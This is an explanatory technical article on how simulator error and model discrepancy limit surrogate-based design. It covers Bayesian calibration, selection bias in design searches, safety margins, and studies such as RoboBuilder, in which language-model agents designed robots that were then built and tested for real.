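| Scoring networks, compared with simulations | 0.107 | 0.0132 | 0.0451 |
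| Proposed shapes, compared with the request | 0.125 | 0.0106 | 0.0318 |
| Best of ten, compared with the request | 0.122 | 0.0095 | 0.0294 |

Only the first row involves a simulator. The other two compare the request with the scoring networks' predictions. For drag and moment, the proposed shapes appear to miss the request by less than the scoring networks' typical error. Selection improved the drag by 0.0011, less than a tenth of that error. Random errors would largely average out over the 2,048 test requests, but errors shared by the inverse model and the scoring networks would not. They may share errors because they learned from the same collection of simulations.

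Shared errors reduce the detection rate d in the decision rule. A checker may detect 80% of errors in general but only 20% of those made by a model trained on the same data. At the 20% rate, the fine run in the earlier example would be worth 7.3 hours after a pass instead of 2.0. To measure the relevant rate, an engineer has to simulate some of the inverse model's proposed designs, because held-out cases from the training set do not include that model's mistakes.

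A learned checker runs so quickly that it can be worth using even with a low detection rate, provided that nobody treats a pass as proof. De Campos and colleagues call validation with classical tools a requirement, and recommend it for final designs when a failure could be serious. Simulating 20 finalists at two minutes each would take 40 minutes on one core, so there is little reason to skip it here. However, those runs would use the solver that produced the training data, and nobody has yet validated that dataset against experiments or more detailed simulations.

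## When the simulator is wrong

Every check so far has compared a learned model with a simulator, and the simulator can also be wrong. Running the flow solver on the 20 finalist airfoils, for example, would show whether the networks reproduced that solver's results, but not how the shapes perform in a wind tunnel.

### Two errors and a check for one of them

For a design x, let f(x) be the surrogate's prediction, s(x) the simulator's result and r(x) the real behaviour. The surrogate's total error is

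f(x) − r(x) = [f(x) − s(x)] + [s(x) − r(x)]

Running the simulator measures the difference between the learned model's prediction and the simulated value, and using the simulated value instead of the prediction removes that difference. The error between the simulated value and reality stays the same. If the solver's numerical error is negligible, this remaining error is model discrepancy, which persists even when the program solves its equations exactly. Only a measurement of the real system can reveal it.

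Suppose a real beam bends 10% more than the simulator predicts. For a beam of length 3.15, the surrogate predicts a deflection of 27, the simulator predicts 31.2, and the real deflection is 34.4. The check detects only 4.2 of the surrogate's error of 7.4. The correction loop settles on a length of 3, where the real deflection is 29.7, still 10% over the limit.

A check against the simulator helps more when the surrogate's error relative to the simulator is large compared with the simulator's own error. If both errors are typically 10% and independent, the total is about 14%, and the check lowers it to 10%. If the surrogate is already within 2% of a simulator that is off by 10%, the check lowers the total only from 10.2% to 10%. Measurements are then a better use of the budget than more simulator runs.

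A surrogate can agree with the simulator that produced its training data and still be wrong about the real system, because it learns the simulator's errors too. If the simulator leaves out the beam's own weight, a surrogate trained on its output will too, and the two will agree however heavy the beam is. The same limit applies to the reported results for PROBE, a classifier that labels an atomic model's predictions as reliable or unreliable. Mehdi and colleagues report that PROBE was right for 97.9% of the molecules it classified with at least 99% confidence. The predictions it called reliable in that group had an average error of 0.58 kilocalories per mole. Both figures use quantum-mechanical calculations as the reference, so they would be the same even if those calculations disagreed with experiment.

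### Fitting a wrong simulator to measurements

An engineer with some measurements can adjust the simulator's uncertain parameters, such as a friction coefficient, until the output matches. In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a formulation that allows for the error that remains even with the best parameters:

z = ρ·η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is a measurement under conditions x, η(x, θ) is the simulator's output with parameters θ, and ρ is a scale factor. The discrepancy δ(x) is an unknown function of the conditions, and ε is measurement noise. The method represents δ with a Gaussian process, which FLARE also uses for atomic forces, and estimates δ and the parameters together.

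A small example in O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows what happens without the discrepancy term. A machine turns effort x into work. The simulator computes the work as βx, where β is the efficiency without friction. The real machine loses more to friction as the effort grows, and produces 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). The true β is therefore 0.65, the slope at very small efforts. O'Hagan fitted β to artificial measurements with noise, and the table gives the estimates with their standard errors:

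| Measurements | Efforts from 0.1 to 4 | Efforts from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0.529 |

More measurements make the wrong estimate look more certain. With efforts from 0.1 to 4, the estimate is 3 standard errors below the true value after 11 measurements and more than 6 below it after 91.

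Adding δ(x) removes most of the false certainty but does not recover β, because every value of β has a discrepancy that makes it fit perfectly. At an effort of 2, the machine produces 1.18 units of work. The simulator gives 1.30 with β = 0.65, which requires a discrepancy of −0.12, and 1.00 with β = 0.5, which requires +0.18. The discrepancy can offset the change in β at every other effort too, so we could not tell which value is correct even with unlimited data. The scale factor ρ adds another ambiguity because it enters only through the product ρβ. A scale of 1.3 with β = 0.5 gives the same output as a scale of 1 with β = 0.65.

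This matters little for predictions within the measured range, where the data determine the sum of the simulator output and the discrepancy δ. Outside that range, the data provide no information about δ. At an effort of 6, the simulator with β fitted to efforts up to 4 predicts 3.39 units of work, while the machine produces 3.00. With the true β, the simulator would predict 3.90, which is less accurate because the error is in the equation and the fitted β partly compensates for it.

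Separating the parameter from the discrepancy δ takes knowledge from outside the data. O'Hagan knew that friction losses are zero at zero effort and then increase, so he required δ to be zero and flat at x = 0 and falling at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan studied the same kind of problem in 2014 and recovered the true parameter only with realistic assumptions about the discrepancy. An engineer who suspects that a simulator is wrong but does not know where or in which direction cannot supply such assumptions.

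### How search selects flattering errors

Suppose an engineer simulates many bracket designs, each of which would really carry 100 kilograms. The simulator's errors are normally distributed across designs, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 kilograms. The engineer picks the design with the highest simulated load.

| Designs simulated | Average simulated load of the winner | Chance that at least one design appears to carry 110 kg |
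|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 kg | 2% |
| 10 | 107.7 kg | 21% |
| 100 | 112.5 kg | 90% |
| 1,000 | 116.2 kg | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 119.3 kg | almost 100% |

The winner always carries 100 kilograms in reality, so the excess in the middle column is entirely bias. This bias keeps growing with the number of designs, though slowly, roughly as the square root of its logarithm. Simulating the winner again will not expose the bias, because the program returns the same number. This is objective hacking, but it exploits the simulator's errors instead of the surrogate's. A better search algorithm or a faster computer can therefore increase the gap between the predicted load and the real one.

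Real designs differ in quality, so selection does some good. Suppose their true loads have a mean of 100 kilograms and a standard deviation of 10, and the simulator's error still has a standard deviation of 5. The best of 100 designs will appear to carry 128 kilograms on average, 28 more than the mean. The true loads account for 10²/(10² + 5²), or 80%, of the variance in the simulated loads, so about 80% of that lead is real and the chosen bracket will carry about 122 kilograms. If the two standard deviations were swapped, only 20% of the lead would be real, and the bracket would carry about 106.

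An error shared equally by all the designs does not affect their ranking. If every simulated load is 10 kilograms too high, the best design still ranks first, although it may fail a fixed requirement. Errors that vary between designs are more dangerous, especially if they are large in one region, because a search that follows improvements will move into that region and stay there.

### Robots that crossed only in simulation

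In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem with physical robots. They gave four language-model agents a stock of toy-brick parts and motors and asked them to design small robots that could cross ten obstacles, such as a wall, a rope and a narrow bridge, at three levels of difficulty. The agents had up to 30 simulations for each task. If those failed, they had 30 more and could design a 3D-printed part. The researchers built every design that passed in simulation and ran it on a real course with the same motor commands.

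The first simulator used public data about the parts. Fifteen robots passed in simulation, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears lifted out of mesh. One type of pin resisted turning with less than a fifth of the assumed torque.

One of the agents, Claude Opus 5.5, then improved the simulator. It asked for simple bench tests, such as tilting a board until a brick slid, and compared films of real runs with their simulations. It added effects that the first version lacked, including joints that come apart under load and a battery whose voltage sags. The improved simulator correctly predicted 35 of 38 filmed runs, including 9 of 10 set aside for validation. The agents designed new robots with it, and 57 of the 86 that passed in simulation (66%) crossed in reality:

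| Level | Simulated passes built | Crossed in reality | Workable candidates that would explain this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 30 (77%) | 27% |
| 2 | 28 | 19 (68%) | 19% |
| 3 | 19 | 8 (42%) | 7% |

The simulator may be as accurate on the new robots as it was in validation, despite the difference between 90% and 66%. The validation figure covers both predicted passes and predicted failures, while the 66% covers only designs that the agents submitted because they had passed. Suppose the simulator is right for 90% of workable designs and 90% of unworkable ones. If 19% of the designs it examines are workable, then out of every 100 designs it correctly passes 0.9 × 19 = 17.1 and wrongly passes 0.1 × 81 = 8.1, so 68% of its passes are correct. The last column of the table gives the share of workable candidates that would produce each result. If so, the simulator is equally accurate at every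 level, and its passes become less reliable because workable designs become rarer.

That is only one possible explanation. Nine out of ten is also a result from a small sample, compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 55% and almost 100%. The agent kept a change to the simulator only if it held on the validation runs, so those runs helped to select the simulator they were meant to test. Some real failures came from uneven assembly or parts working loose, which a simulation of a perfectly built robot cannot predict.

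Nehme and colleagues then returned each of the 18 real failures at levels 1 and 2 to the agent that had designed the robot, along with the films. The agent could make a small change to its copy of the simulator, as long as the change made the failed robot fail in simulation too. Most agents also stated ranges for parameters that they could not determine from the films. A new design had to pass the usual test and at least three of five further simulations with varied parameters and motor behaviour. This process resolved 13 of the 18 failures, and the share of robots that crossed rose from 73% to 93%.

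The films' contribution is hard to determine. Only failed robots got a second attempt, so the success rate could not fall. Completely new designs would also have resolved about 13 of the 18 failed tasks if they had succeeded at the original 73% rate. The failed tasks were probably harder than average, so new designs would probably have done worse, but the experiment has no comparison group that redesigned without the films. Nehme and colleagues also state that they did not separate the effect of correcting the simulator from that of seeing the failure.

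### Learning the correction from real behaviour

Calibration can also correct the simulator's output instead of the simulator itself. *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Framework For Updating Digital Twins* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm. The arm's digital twin, a simulator built to match that particular machine, left out communication delays and the play in the gears. One network imitated the twin, and a second learned from 90 real movements how much delay and position error to add.

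Huang and colleagues used the corrected movements to train a program that recognises eight kinds of motor fault. When they trained it on the original simulations, it recognised only 6% of healthy movements as healthy. Those simulations contained only ideal movements, so the program classified the ordinary delay of a working arm as a fault. Training on the corrected simulations raised the figure to 62% and the average accuracy over all nine classes from 67% to 75%. They did not test a program trained directly on the 90 real movements, so it is unclear how much the simulator added to the measurements.

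Their correction only has to reproduce the arm's position, not describe what happens inside the motors. This avoids the problem of separating parameters from discrepancy, but it gives little reason to trust predictions for a different arm or a much faster movement.

A robot can also collect such measurements while it works. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAda*, consider a robot controlled by a trained network that takes camera images and returns movement commands. A worn joint or a hidden load changes how the robot responds, and the images do not show it. RoboAda leaves the network alone and corrects its commands:

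1. After each short sequence of movements, a model trained on the original robot computes the command ν that would have produced the observed motion on that robot.
2. The program compares ν with the command x that it actually sent. It considers three explanations: nothing has changed (ν = x), the response has a new gain and offset (ν = ax + b), or the offset also depends on the robot's state, for example on whether it holds something.
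3. It weights each explanation by how well it predicted the new values of ν before being fitted to them.
4. It chooses the next commands to minimise the expected squared error under these weights.

Suppose the plan calls for a movement of 0.4 and the evidence suggests that the robot moves only half as far as commanded, a gain of 0.5. If the program were certain of this, it would send 0.8. If it gave equal weight to gains of 0.5 and 1, it would send 0.48, and with 90% of the weight on the lower gain it would send 0.68. The correction stays small while the evidence for the lower gain is weak.

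The gain and offset resemble ρ and δ in Kennedy and O'Hagan's formulation. The data can separate them only if the commands vary. For example, a robot that always receives the command 0.4 and moves by 0.2 could have a gain of 0.5 or an offset of −0.2. In the tests, the estimated gain reached its true value within four to six sequences.

The correction raised the average success rate across five control networks and eleven physical changes from 27.8% to 62.9%. When nothing had changed, it lowered the success rate by at most 4 percentage points. Keeping the "no change" explanation was important under random disturbances. Under these disturbances, one network's success rate fell from 58.9% to 50.9% with the gain-and-offset model alone, because that model fitted the noise, but rose to 62.8% with the weighted combination.

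All of these tests took place in simulation, with another version of the simulator as the "real" robot. Most of the changes were forces, delays, gains and offsets that different commands can at least partly undo. The tests on joints left out play in the gears, one of the effects missing from the digital twin of the robot arm. The results show that the method can identify changes it is able to represent. A trial on a physical robot would show how many real changes the method can represent.

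### When the reference is a quantum calculation

For learned interatomic potentials, DFT is the simulator, and more DFT data cannot correct errors in DFT itself. In the silver iodide study, the energy barrier from DFT dynamics was 0.021 eV higher than the measured one. If nothing else differed, this would slow the silver ions' jumps by a factor of about 1.8 at 420 K. Part of the gap may come from the measurement or from the small number of atoms that DFT can simulate.

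The learned potential's barrier happened to lie between the DFT and experimental values. Running more DFT calculations would probably move it closer to the DFT value and further from the experimental one.

Developers can fit a potential to measurements as well as to DFT. They cannot measure the force on each atom, but they can measure averages over many arrangements of atoms, such as density or stiffness. To find how a small change in the potential would alter such an average, they can reweight arrangements from an earlier simulation. If the change raises an arrangement's energy by ΔE, its weight becomes exp(−ΔE/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. This is importance sampling, so very uneven weights are again a sign that the samples no longer suffice.

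If two arrangements with volumes of 10 and 11 are equally common in a simulation, the average volume is 10.5. Matching a measured average of 10.6 requires the larger arrangement to be 1.5 times as common as the smaller one. At room temperature, lowering the larger arrangement's energy by about 0.01 eV would do this, but so would raising the smaller one's energy by the same amount. The measurement therefore determines only the difference between the two energies. A potential has thousands of parameters, so many different corrections will fit a few measured averages. Keeping the DFT data in the fit limits how much the potential can change, but relies on DFT being roughly right where no measurements exist.

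### Margins, second simulators and physical tests

All of these corrections need measurements. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* notes that estimates of the discrepancy depend heavily on the number of measurements. When there are only a few, *Discussion*, a guide published with the simulator-imitating software mogp-emulator, recommends asking experts to judge how wrong the simulator is likely to be.

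An engineer who knows the typical size of the error can add a safety margin, but the margin must grow with the number of candidates searched. In the bracket example, suppose every candidate falls just short of the required load. To keep the chance of accepting one of them at 5%, a single candidate needs a margin of 8 kilograms, the best of 100 needs 16, and the best of 10,000 needs 22. A margin based on the simulator's accuracy for ordinary designs is therefore too small for the winner of a large search. A margin of this kind also does not protect against failures the simulator leaves out, such as buckling in a program that computes only bending.

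A second simulator with different assumptions can help expose errors that make a design look better than it is. If the two simulators' errors were independent and equally large, there would be a 5% chance that at least one of the 100 brackets appeared to carry 110 kilograms in both, compared with 90% in one simulator alone. The second simulator is most informative when the engineer runs it only on the design that won the search, because its result for that design then has no selection bias. However, two programs often share material data or a turbulence model, and their agreement is weak evidence against errors in what they share. RoboBuilder's varied simulations have a similar limit because they change the parameters but keep most of the equations.

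Staying within the range where measurements support the simulator is safer still. In another of O'Hagan's examples, an object in a cooling liquid warms up and then cools. A simulator fitted to measurements from the first unit of time, while the object was still warming, predicted a peak temperature of 19.4 at time 5.0. The real peak was 12.2 at time 2.2. When fitted to measurements up to time 4, the simulator predicted a peak of 11.9 at time 2.5. But engineers often search for designs outside the measured range, and they then have to choose between a less ambitious design and new measurements.

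Building the finalists tests both parts of the error at once. In RoboBuilder this took about 1.8 hours per robot, which was feasible for the 86 robots that passed but would have been impractical for all 12,774 different robots that the agents simulated. If each finalist had an independent 66% chance of working, building three would give a 96% chance of at least one success. The real chance is lower because finalists for the same task are likely to share a simulator error, so choosing finalists that work in different ways helps.

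### When a flawed simulator is still useful

A flawed simulator can still be much better than none. Without a simulator, Opus 5.5 wrote one design for each of the ten easiest obstacles, and two of them passed when Nehme and colleagues simulated them. With up to 30 simulations per obstacle, it found a passing design for all ten, and eight of those crossed their obstacles in reality. Some of the improvement came from the extra attempts, but without the simulator Opus 5.5 would have had to build each design to find out whether it worked.

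A simulator helps engineers choose designs if workable designs pass more often than unworkable ones. If 20% of candidates work, an engineer who picks them at random must build five on average to find one that works. If 66% of the candidates that pass in simulation work, the average falls to about 1.5. The simulator can therefore save much building time even though a third of the designs it passes don't work. This advantage disappears when unworkable designs pass just as often, which is more likely with a search because it selects designs that pass for any reason.

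For a single prediction, replacing the surrogate's value with the simulated one reduces the average squared error if the two parts of the error are independent, but it can increase the error in a particular case. If the real beam of length 3.15 bent 15% less than the simulator predicts, it would sink by 26.6. The surrogate's 27 would then be almost right by luck, and an engineer who relied on the simulator's 31.2 would shorten a beam that already met the limit.

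A flawed simulator can also reject good designs, and this error is harder to notice because nobody builds what the simulator rejects. RoboBuilder provides limited evidence of this from a separate task, in which each agent designed one robot for all ten obstacles. Nehme and colleagues tested each robot on every real course, regardless of the simulated result. Two of the four robots crossed six obstacles in reality but only five in simulation. The only way to find out how often this happens is to build a few rejected designs on purpose, similar to randomly checking predictions that raise no alarm.
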